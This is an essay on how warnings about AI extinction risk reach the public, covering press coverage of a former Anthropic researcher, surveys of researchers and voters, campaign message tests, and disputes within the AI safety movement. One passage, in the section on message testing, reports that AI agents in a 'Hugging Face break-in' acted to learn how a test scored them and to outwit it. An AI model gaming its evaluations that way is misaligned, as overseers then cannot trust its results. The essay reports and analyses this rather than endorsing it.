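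*Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, published in Albanian by Mesazhi, relays BBC interviews with several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and were sceptical of the warnings. Some replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears exaggerated because he gave so little detail or evidence. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, attributed some of the mockery to the age of the idea, saying that employees had not suddenly started to think the previous week that AI would kill everyone. Jain's point is only weak evidence against Coxon, who never claimed that the fear was new.

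Other critics disputed the danger itself. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that extinction "isn't a credible risk". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending humanity by 2030 at zero, according to Forbes' *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*. They may be right, but Coxon could still be right about his colleagues. The cybersecurity researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the extinction arguments as science fiction in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. But he also thought the arguments helped the companies recruit "certain types of folks", which suggests that some people building AI find them convincing.

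None of this evidence comes from a random sample. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, which attracts worried people, and the BBC's sceptics may have been keen to talk because the warnings annoyed them. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, where senior staff confirmed the claim under their own names and nobody has publicly contradicted it. It is much weaker for OpenAI, even by Coxon's account, and weaker still for the whole industry.

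Headline writers often turned Coxon's claim about other people's fears into his own prediction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* kept the original meaning, since its full headline has him warning that AI's builders fear it could kill us all. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* attributes the words "AI could kill us all by end of decade" to Coxon himself. The headline of Forlini's (2026) *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* makes the same change. TechCentral.ie found that many news reports had printed some variant of "Artificial intelligence could kill off humanity within the decade", a sentence that attributes the belief to no one.

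Coxon doesn't reject the view these headlines gave him. He told his interviewer that he was "definitely a doomer" if that means thinking we will die unless we change course. But the headlines left out the part of his warning that readers could hope to check. They also made a claim about an entire workforce look like one young man's opinion, which could make the warning easier to dismiss. Many of the same articles printed his exact words further down.

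The coverage probably mattered more than usual here, because fewer people saw the claim in his own thread than saw the thread's opening post. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the opening post, about companies gambling with people's lives, had passed 150 million views by 10 September. The later post, with the claim about his colleagues' beliefs, had 24.1 million when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it that day. One person can account for several views, and the two counts may have been taken at different times, but many people probably first read the claim in someone else's summary.

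Coxon qualified his warnings mostly in interviews. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models aren't intelligent enough, International Business Times reports. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But he also used interviews to make more alarming statements. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic saw the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

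Two journalists have described the impression all this created. Franzen wrote that anyone reading the headlines could understandably think AI models were about to wipe out the human species. Forbes wrote that people could easily think the whole industry feared losing control of AI, which it doesn't. Both guesses about readers are plausible, but neither journalist asked readers what they thought.

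Some retellings also made the message milder. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article published by the protest group Pull the Plug, accuses journalists of repeating round numbers without asking for evidence. The same article gives Hubinger's estimate as 10 per cent, when Hubinger had said more than 10 per cent.

### "Twelve years" to save the climate

Climate campaigners faced a version of this problem earlier, and theirs is better documented. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that global warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. To stay at or near that level, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

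The Guardian reported in its headline that we had "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". In January 2019 the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described young people as thinking that the world would end in twelve years if nobody addressed climate change. The deadline for cutting emissions had turned into a prediction of when the world would end. Ocasio-Cortez later mocked people who had taken her literally. The Guardian's headline was defensible if readers understood it as a deadline for action. In *Now or Never* (2019), the climate communication researchers Max Boykoff and Olivia Pearman examined how media coverage of the report had shaped such deadlines.

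Some scientists who wanted faster action objected to the 2030 deadline. Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, asked protesters in an article for The Conversation to "stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030". He pointed out that bad things were already happening, that every half a degree mattered, and that the IPCC had not identified 1.5°C as a cliff edge. The slogan could therefore mislead people into thinking that 2030 was doomsday and that the years before it were safe. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) that the IPCC should openly challenge the deadline.

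Articles like these show that the slogan departed from the report, but they don't show how many people believed the world would end in 2030. Allen could still correct the slogan by pointing to a text that scientists had written together and governments had approved. AI researchers have no equivalent text on the chance of extinction. Someone who wants to correct an exaggerated or watered-down version of Coxon's sentence would need to know how many of the people building AI hold which beliefs.

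## Surveys of expert opinion and of public belief about AI risk

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to people in industry and universities who have published in leading academic venues for AI. The survey covers the whole field rather than just the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is only an indirect check on Jacob Coxon's claim about his colleagues, but a much better check on claims about what "AI researchers" think.

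### What AI researchers answer

The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the survey's main question on catastrophe, which is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered in the latest round, with a mean estimate of 18 per cent and a median of 10. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives quartiles that are apparently from the same survey. A quarter of researchers said 1 per cent or less, a quarter said 25 per cent or more, and the highest answer was 100.

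With a median estimate of 10 per cent, one speaker can honestly say that at least half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and another can honestly say that at least half put it at 10 per cent or less.

Holly Elmore's claim that over half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction is close to this result, although she leaves out disempowerment. Her other claim, that about 30 per cent think extinction more likely than not, doesn't match it, because no more than a quarter of researchers put the chance above 25 per cent. She may have had a different survey in mind.

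The wording of the question also matters. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts randomly gave researchers different versions. Depending on the version, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and the median was either 5 or 10 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median. This may have happened between the last two rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the main question in 2023. The median has since doubled, but the mean has risen by less than two percentage points.

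Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think that worried researchers didn't dominate the 2023 round, which had a 15 per cent response rate. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

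That last check removes the enthusiasts, but it can't account for researchers who ignored the invitation because they thought the subject silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 per cent of non-respondents may have declined because of their opinions. Suppose this is true of the latest round, that all of these people would have answered below 10 per cent, and that the other non-respondents share the respondents' views. If 50 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 46 per cent. The median might then fall back to 5 per cent, but a large minority of the field would still be very worried.

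Other gaps in the sample bias the results in the opposite direction. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the risk. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article, criticises the survey and discusses effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In response to worries about its funders, AI Impacts says it has little reason to please them because money for this work has been easy to find.

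Another survey gives almost the opposite impression. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them, and concluded that researchers are not especially concerned about extinction. AI Impacts criticises what is probably the same survey for its 4 per cent response rate.

Both surveys could be right, though, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and the chance of harmful misinformation at nearly 100 per cent might well worry more about misinformation. If a campaigner cites AI Impacts and a company spokesman cites the London team, their audiences will get different ideas of what researchers think, even though neither speaker has misquoted anyone.

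The word "catastrophe" can mislead readers in a similar way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Its 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, where "catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and 50 deaths would be enough to count. A headline about "AI disaster" could refer to an event of that size or to extinction, which would kill more than a hundred million times as many people.

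All the AI Impacts figures predate the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. More recently, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 64 per cent of them found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The sample is too small and too different from the earlier ones to show a trend.

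### How worried the movement's own members are

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent, about two and a half times that of the typical AI researcher, and their mean was 34 per cent. A reader who knows the movement only from the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would probably expect much higher estimates.

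Audiences at AI safety events may be more worried than the movement's leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard in which attendees estimated the risk before the event began. The median fell between 40 and 60 per cent, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and their question differed slightly from the one AI Impacts used, so their answers don't show that the movement had misled them. It would be interesting to know what they thought the speakers' estimates were.

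Filmed interviews give a more vivid picture of insiders' opinions, but not a representative one. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about a half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 per cent. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. In Enke's experiment, a one-line hint reduced selection neglect, which suggests that such a warning could help viewers. It should appear beside the videos, because many people who see a short clip will never read the project's FAQ.

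### What the public says

Polls of the public differ in who ran them and in the choices they offered. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports figures from a Yahoo News poll, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports figures from a Data for Progress poll. The AI Policy Institute designed and ran the poll it reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

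| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
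| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries | Pause the development of more powerful AI, or continue? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. Asked to agree or disagree with single statements, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. A campaigner could truthfully quote the 82 per cent, and an opponent could truthfully reply that only 21 per cent wanted a ban.

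One of the institute's headings is selective. It reads, in part, "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans, which is true of the eight measures in the chart below it. But elsewhere in the same report, Republican support is 61 per cent for government-led safety standards and 49 per cent for coordinating with allies. Someone who sees only the chart will overestimate Republican support for oversight.

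CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This is consistent with 68 per cent backing a bill to ban superintelligence, since a person could want most AI development to continue slowly and still want nobody to build a superintelligence.

### Why a worried public may not be a misled one

Comparing the 53 per cent of Americans who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity with the typical researcher's 10 per cent does not show that campaigners have frightened people, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability. The answer "somewhat likely" also has no fixed meaning. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent might choose it because 10 per cent seems a lot when everyone's life is at stake.

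Public First's poll for Politico gave respondents more detailed options. On average across the six countries, 12 per cent of people said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 26 per cent saw a moderate risk. Between 22 and 33 per cent, depending on the country, saw a very low risk or none. About a quarter of AI researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less, which most people would presumably also call very low. On this crude comparison, the public looks roughly as divided as the experts.

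Even if the public were much more worried than experts, campaigners might not be the reason. YouGov asked its question eleven months before Coxon's post, so the post can't explain the answers. Some people may have heard what experts think and disagreed, and others may have got their fears from films or asked a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers 241 language models gave to the AI Impacts question, and the 10% in its title matches the latest median among human experts.

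Much of the public's worry about AI concerns relationships and purpose rather than extinction. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69 per cent of American adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. Nearly two-thirds thought it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Someone with these fears can be very concerned about AI without having an opinion about p(doom).

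A calm public could also be misinformed. If people were calm because they thought hardly any researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, the survey results would show that they were wrong about researchers, however large or small the real danger was.

*Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that the public considers researchers' warnings authentic. People who trust the warnings may rely heavily on whichever version they read, which makes it more important to find out what they think the experts said. Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, just after Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent had reached the newspapers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his claim about the next decade correctly, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade".

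### Which messages test well

Campaigners can test which messages work before using them. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script so researchers can see how they react to each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes two rounds of these tests in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

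Engagious, the firm that ran them, recommends a message in four steps:

1. Start with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy.
2. Move on to emerging problems, using the Hugging Face break-in as the example.
3. Introduce future dangers: people causing catastrophes with AI, people using it to control others, and AI itself threatening humanity.
4. Propose specific rules, such as a "kill switch" and government tests of AI systems.

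In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies were worried. That argument persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives, so Engagious replaced it with the story of the break-in. The new version was much more persuasive, and it horrified many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident.

Engagious concludes that what had seemed like conjecture became reality. That is true of the hacking, but the catastrophe is still a forecast. According to Smartmania, investigators found that the agents took part mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. A listener who hears about the break-in just before a warning that AI might threaten humanity could assume that the agents wanted to harm people. The story is still evidence about whether companies can control their systems, but the script would be less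 misleading if it included the agents' apparent motive.

The Seismic Foundation, working with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, published message tests in November 2025. Warnings about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while concrete messages about jobs and children did best at mobilising people. This fits the advice from Engagious to start with current problems, although its script still includes catastrophe.

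Separate groups that follow such tests could easily leave out the same things. Suppose there are ten important true points about AI risk and each campaign has room for four. If five groups choose their four at random, each point has a 60 per cent chance of being left out of any one campaign and about an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵) of being left out of all five. An audience that hears every group would typically hear about nine of the ten. If all five groups instead use the four points that scored best in the same test, the audience hears only those four.

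Leaving points out could make the danger seem smaller or larger. Engagious found that people supported its proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a group that only wants those rules could stop mentioning extinction. But a script that leaves no room for uncertainty would probably also omit that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less, which would make experts seem more alarmed than they are.

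Groups with different goals needn't settle on such similar messages. A lobbying group wants a message that persuades undecided voters, while a protest group may want one that gets a few hundred committed people onto the street. They would test messages on different people and judge success differently. The tests would also be more useful to honest campaigners if they measured what listeners believed afterwards as well as how much they liked the script.

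### Asking the public what experts believe

A direct test would be to ask members of the public to guess the experts' answers. Pollsters might say, "Think of 100 AI researchers. How many would put the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more?" In the same month, they should ask a new sample of researchers to estimate that chance. Otherwise, they might mark a correct guess from late 2026 as wrong because researchers thought differently in December 2024.

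Suppose that 50 out of 100 researchers give a chance of 10 per cent or more. Pollsters randomly divide 1,000 members of the public into four groups of 250, show three of the groups four real statements by researchers, and then ask everyone to guess how many of the 100 researchers gave a chance that high.

| What the group reads | Average guess | Average guess minus 50 | Average distance from 50 |
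|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | +5 | 25 |
| Four very worried researchers | 75 | +25 | 28 |
| Four unworried researchers | 35 | −15 | 24 |
| Four researchers chosen at random | 52 | +2 | 15 |

The average guess in the group that reads nothing is only five too high, but the typical person in it is wrong by 25. Many guesses are far too low and many are far too high, so the errors mostly cancel out in the average.

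The 23-point difference between the second and last groups is the effect of hearing only the most worried speakers instead of a fair sample. This bears on the third condition for collective misleading, that the pattern of speaking helps to cause the false belief. Even if guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points, groups of this size would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 7 or 8 points. The experiment would show only what the statements can do to people who read them. To find out how the real mixture of news has affected people's beliefs, pollsters would need to ask people about their usual sources and repeat the poll before and after big stories.

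This version of the test has a flaw, because people who have no idea often guess 50, which is the right answer in the example. Pollsters could also ask how many researchers give an estimate above 25 per cent. In the latest AI Impacts survey the answer is at most 25 in 100, so someone who says 50 to both questions is probably guessing.

The same method would work for public beliefs about the movement. Pollsters could ask the public how many of 100 AI safety leaders think a catastrophe is more likely than not, then ask the leaders whether they think so. No more than half of the 59 people at the February summit can have held that view. If the public guessed 90, it would be wrong about the movement even if it was right about researchers in general.

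Pollsters could then tell a random half of participants the correct figures and ask everyone whether they would sign a petition for a pause. Comparing the two halves would show whether the campaign was gaining signatures from people who guessed too high or losing them from people who guessed too low.

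## The argument within the movement about tactical silence and simple messages

Since at least 2023, members of the AI safety movement have accused each other of misleading the public. Most of the argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and almost everyone in it has a stake: some run rival organisations, some are raising money, and some have friends at the AI companies. Their accounts are good evidence of how members decide what to say in public, but weaker evidence of what the public came to believe.

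### The charge that insiders hid their wish for a halt

Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accuse much of the movement of hiding how much it wants AI development to stop. Both men were then at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They say that too many of the people they met reasoned like this:

1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that is infeasible.
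2. So I will argue for something feasible instead.
3. If I sound extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible policy.
4. So I will be tactical about what I say, without telling outright lies.

The feasible policy in October 2023 was "responsible scaling", in which an AI company commits to adopting particular safeguards before its models reach particular levels of ability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour claim that many safety people praised these policies loudly while privately thinking that a saner world would stop. They say that, as a result, outsiders often told them most of the community disagreed with them.

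If they are right, safety people collectively gave the public false reassurance. Suppose 60 out of 100 safety people want a halt, but only ten say so and the other 50 talk only about company policies. An outsider who counts public statements will think 10 per cent want a halt, although nobody has said anything false. The ten also look like cranks, which makes it harder for everyone else to speak up. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agrees that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others. But she thinks the words "lying" and "cowardice" don't fit, and says that after moving to Washington she became more sympathetic to people who work with government.

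Leahy and Alfour's charge goes further than their evidence. To show that outsiders had a false belief, they would need to know what insiders privately thought, and their evidence for that comes from conversations that readers can't check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, replied under the essay that many of these people think policies short of a pause would bring the risk below 10 per cent. He himself put the chance of catastrophe very roughly at 35 per cent, but thought a regulator could get it below 5 per cent by enforcing well-designed scaling policies, partly because these would stop development where that looked necessary. A person can therefore be very frightened of AI without secretly wanting an immediate halt.

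The sentence that Leahy and Alfour want everyone to endorse is also ambiguous. It says that all AGI progress should already have stopped, and that "if we don't", there is more than a 10 per cent chance that we all die. Joe Collman, who was otherwise fairly sympathetic to them, pointed out that "if we don't" could mean "if we don't stop today" or "if we never stop", and that few people are considering never stopping under any circumstances.

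The essay calls Christiano's silence the loudest. He replied that he had never hidden his views. He says he often points out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually adds that this would be costly and politically difficult. He had an obvious interest in denying that he had hidden his views, but he had also published a 50 per cent estimate of "doom" that year, which suggests he wasn't trying to reassure the public.

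*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, provides somewhat more independent evidence. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that the field is more split than an outsider might infer. The sample is too small to establish what hundreds of people thought. Still, if outsiders misread the community in 2023, they may have missed its disagreements more than a secret consensus for a halt.

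### Whether it is dishonest to advocate a second-best policy

In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter rejected the word "lying" and gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because that is politically feasible. The commenter wrote that this isn't remotely dishonest unless the campaigner is dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20.

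In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour complained about people who say that lies of omission are not lies. One of them had argued that leaving something out must be different from lying, because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as "nothing but the truth". That seems right about the word "lie", but the oath also suggests that omissions can matter as much as falsehoods, since courts forbid both.

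The wage example works for one campaigner but not for a crowd. If everybody who wants $20 campaigns for $15, onlookers will conclude that nobody wants $20. Each campaigner would admit to wanting $20 if asked, but most onlookers never ask. The way campaigners describe the compromise also matters. A campaigner who says "We want $15 because it's the most we can win" implies that they would like more, whereas one who says "$15 is the sensible middle ground" implies that they think $20 is too much.

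ARC's phrase about a "pragmatic middle ground" led to this dispute in the comments on the essay. Greenblatt said the phrase doesn't imply that no better option exists. Collman replied that it loosely suggests that aiming for a pause isn't sensible, and that offering no argument for this gives a false impression. Greenblatt then partly backed down, saying that perhaps the phrase didn't "strongly" imply this and that ARC would have done better to note that the conclusion wasn't obvious.

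One way to tell acceptable tactics from deception is to ask whether the plan would still work if the speaker announced it to the audience. An adviser can tell a legislator, "I would prefer a halt, but I don't think you can get one, so I'm asking for safety standards." The legislator may still support the standards, though he may reasonably suspect that they are a first step towards a halt. That suspicion makes the adviser's job harder, but the legislator is entitled to it. By contrast, an adviser who hides how worried he is so that the legislator will keep listening can't announce that plan without defeating it.

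People who favour plain speaking can mislead in other ways. In autumn 2023 ControlAI, which opposed responsible scaling, sent a lorry round London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving his estimates. The back of the lorry read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked for Christiano, saw the video as an attack on him. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the quotations were accurate and the advocacy was decent, but worried that viewers would think the people in the video agreed with the rest of the campaign. ControlAI was anonymous at the time. Its website later named its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, but passers-by could not have known about that connection at first.

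### Whether candour costs as much as insiders feared

Tactical silence makes sense only if candour would reduce influence, and ControlAI has since collected some evidence on whether it does. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the group's meetings with British parliamentarians from late 2024 to May 2025. People had told ControlAI that its statement was too strongly worded ever to win support, but she reports that one in three of the lawmakers it met signed it.

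In early 2026 Alfour used this record to renew his charge against other policy groups. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* he says that ControlAI has briefed over 150 lawmakers and that 112 support its campaign. He says the movement avoids telling people about extinction because of a "Spectre", his term for the habit of always finding a respectable alternative. Alfour devised ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers and has raised money for it, so he benefits from the comparison with rival groups.

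A critic replied that only about 35 of the supporters sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. He looked up five of them at random and found only one, Ben Lake, discussing superintelligence. Other readers considered the 112 signatures a major achievement. Either way, the signatures count against the prediction that lawmakers would refuse to sign anything that mentioned extinction.

Lawmakers' support for ControlAI's campaign doesn't show that they will back a halt. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, that superintelligence would compromise security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but it doesn't ask for a ban. On its home page, ControlAI says that we can prevent the risk by prohibiting superintelligence, and soon afterwards reports that over 100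 lawmakers support its campaign on preventing extinction risk. Both sentences accurately describe ControlAI, but a reader could easily conclude that 100 lawmakers want a prohibition. ControlAI publishes the full statement, so a careful reader can find the difference.

Habryka also objected to an earlier ControlAI campaign about deepfakes, which he thought exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics. He guessed that its real aim was to slow AI down for other reasons. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, though he cites it as an example of ControlAI's work before it was able to concentrate on extinction risk. If Habryka's guess is correct, ControlAI could hardly have said that it was campaigning about deepfakes because it feared something else, since that would have made people wonder how much deepfakes mattered.

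### Moderates who talk to companies and radicals who talk to everyone

Buck Shlegeris defends a quieter role for a different reason in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025). He uses "radicals" for people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, and "moderates" for people like himself who look for cheap safety measures that companies might adopt. He argues that moderate work is good for one's thinking. AI company staff know the subject well, so they notice when he bluffs, challenge his weak arguments and sometimes change his mind. Radicals mostly address people who know little about AI, and must first get their attention, so they have less reason to get the details right and more reason to drop caveats and sound confident.

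This is a flattering account of his own job, but he agrees that moderates can become too friendly with AI companies, says he hasn't settled on an overall view, and denies that his argument proves the moderates' strategy right. He also attributes part of the difference to specialisation, since he is excited about many radical projects and could imagine working on them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people who like to be moderate end up believing whatever sounds moderate. He cited a 2021 forecast with a median date of 2050 for AGI and another researcher's 5 per cent estimate of the risk, and thought both were obviously wrong at the time. He misdescribed one step in the 5 per cent estimate and accepted a correction. Another commenter replied that moderate beliefs and moderate strategies are different things. Shlegeris seems to be a good example, because he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly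 lumbering towards the destruction of the world" but spends his days suggesting inexpensive improvements to them.

The public's overall impression depends largely on who hears whom. Shlegeris says that he can make most of his "spicy" remarks privately, to just the people who need to hear them. If he is right about how each kind of audience affects a speaker, the best-informed critics keep correcting the moderates, while the public mostly hears from people whom nobody corrects. The public misses the moderates' caveats and also their alarm, so a legislator who knows Shlegeris only through his proposals might think him much calmer than he is.

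Announcing his plan doesn't undermine it. He posted it on a public forum that AI company staff read, so they know he is trying to get them to spend more on safety, and their cooperation doesn't depend on thinking otherwise.

A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning replied that Shlegeris's picture of radicals didn't match his experience. He cited a campaign about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, in which the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But he admitted that he struggled to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies. He also argued that the two roles complement each other, because radicals make an audience more open to persuasion by moderates. The experiments on invented protest groups modestly support this.

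The volunteer added that the pincer effect wasn't his motive and that he was expressing his real position. His motive matters a great deal, because a campaigner who wants a halt can openly say that demanding one also makes safety standards look reasonable, while a campaigner who wanted only the standards would have to hide why he was demanding a halt.

### The case for and against a mass movement

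Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the movement shouldn't try to recruit the public at all. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that organisers can't build a mass movement on complicated arguments about losing control of AI. They would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality and technology companies, and make very simple claims. He took the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published two weeks later in September 2025, as an early sign of this.

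Simple demands are also hard to change. Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand by now. Road safety campaigners could switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. An AI movement has no agreed way to tell that its slogan is out of date, because nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. A reader replied that populist movements change their demands readily, citing Brexit, but thought this made Leicht's worry about bad policy more serious.

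Leicht also thinks the movement's worst moments would discredit careful researchers, because most people have heard little else about AI safety. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct, which is unlikely if the same donors fund both. He also fears that a manufactured movement would discredit real public concern. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks popular opposition influenced them because they believed nobody had organised it.

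John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, answered furiously that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who may know about the greatest threat to their families. He also said that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts. Leicht replied that anyone may join in, and that he opposes only the strategic "incubating" of popular support.

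Leicht would prefer narrow groups that campaign on issues such as jobs, copyright or child safety. A youth group that cares about child safety can say so openly. But Leicht also values these groups because the public wouldn't identify them as primarily about AI safety, and this advantage would shrink if a funder announced that it supported them as cover for its work on extinction risk. His proposal is therefore open to the accusation of manufactured support that he makes against a mass movement, unless the groups would want the same things without the funding.

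Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has been open about building a movement. It says it wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 American election, and that its ultimate aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Opponents can quote this as proof that the movement was planned, but they would have a harder time claiming that the organisers hid the plan.

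PauseAI argued the opposite of Leicht in a 2026 fundraising appeal, written when its money was due to run out that October. The appeal describes Saskia Bricmont, a Member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI argues that policy experts can persuade politicians like her, but that she has no incentive to act until voters care. It borrows a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which citizens, organisers, reformers inside institutions and rebels need each other. PauseAI sees itself as the organiser and leaves policy details to the reformers.

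The appeal says openly that a pause is a means, not the end goal, and that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". A marcher can read this and still want to march, so PauseAI's choice of a simple demand passes the test. Its account of its supporters is more doubtful. It claimed that people who came to the London march over current harms had converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. One attendee, who supports PauseAI's existence and was considering a donation, saw no such convergence and said the organisers had agreed on the pause before the march began. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned extinction. If this account is right, donors may have thought the marchers more united than they were, and bystanders may not have realised how frightened PauseAI is.

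PauseAI has tried to limit the damage that one branch can do to the others. National chapters use its name under a licence that the international body can revoke, and they refer important press requests to its communications director. These measures don't give it control over PauseAI US. One commenter wrote that he wouldn't give the international PauseAI a dollar while it shared a name with PauseAI US and failed to explain how closely the two had once worked together. He said Holly Elmore had repeatedly attacked him personally, but even with that grievance, his reaction is an example of the guilt by association that Leicht describes.

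### The complaint that caveats weakened the message

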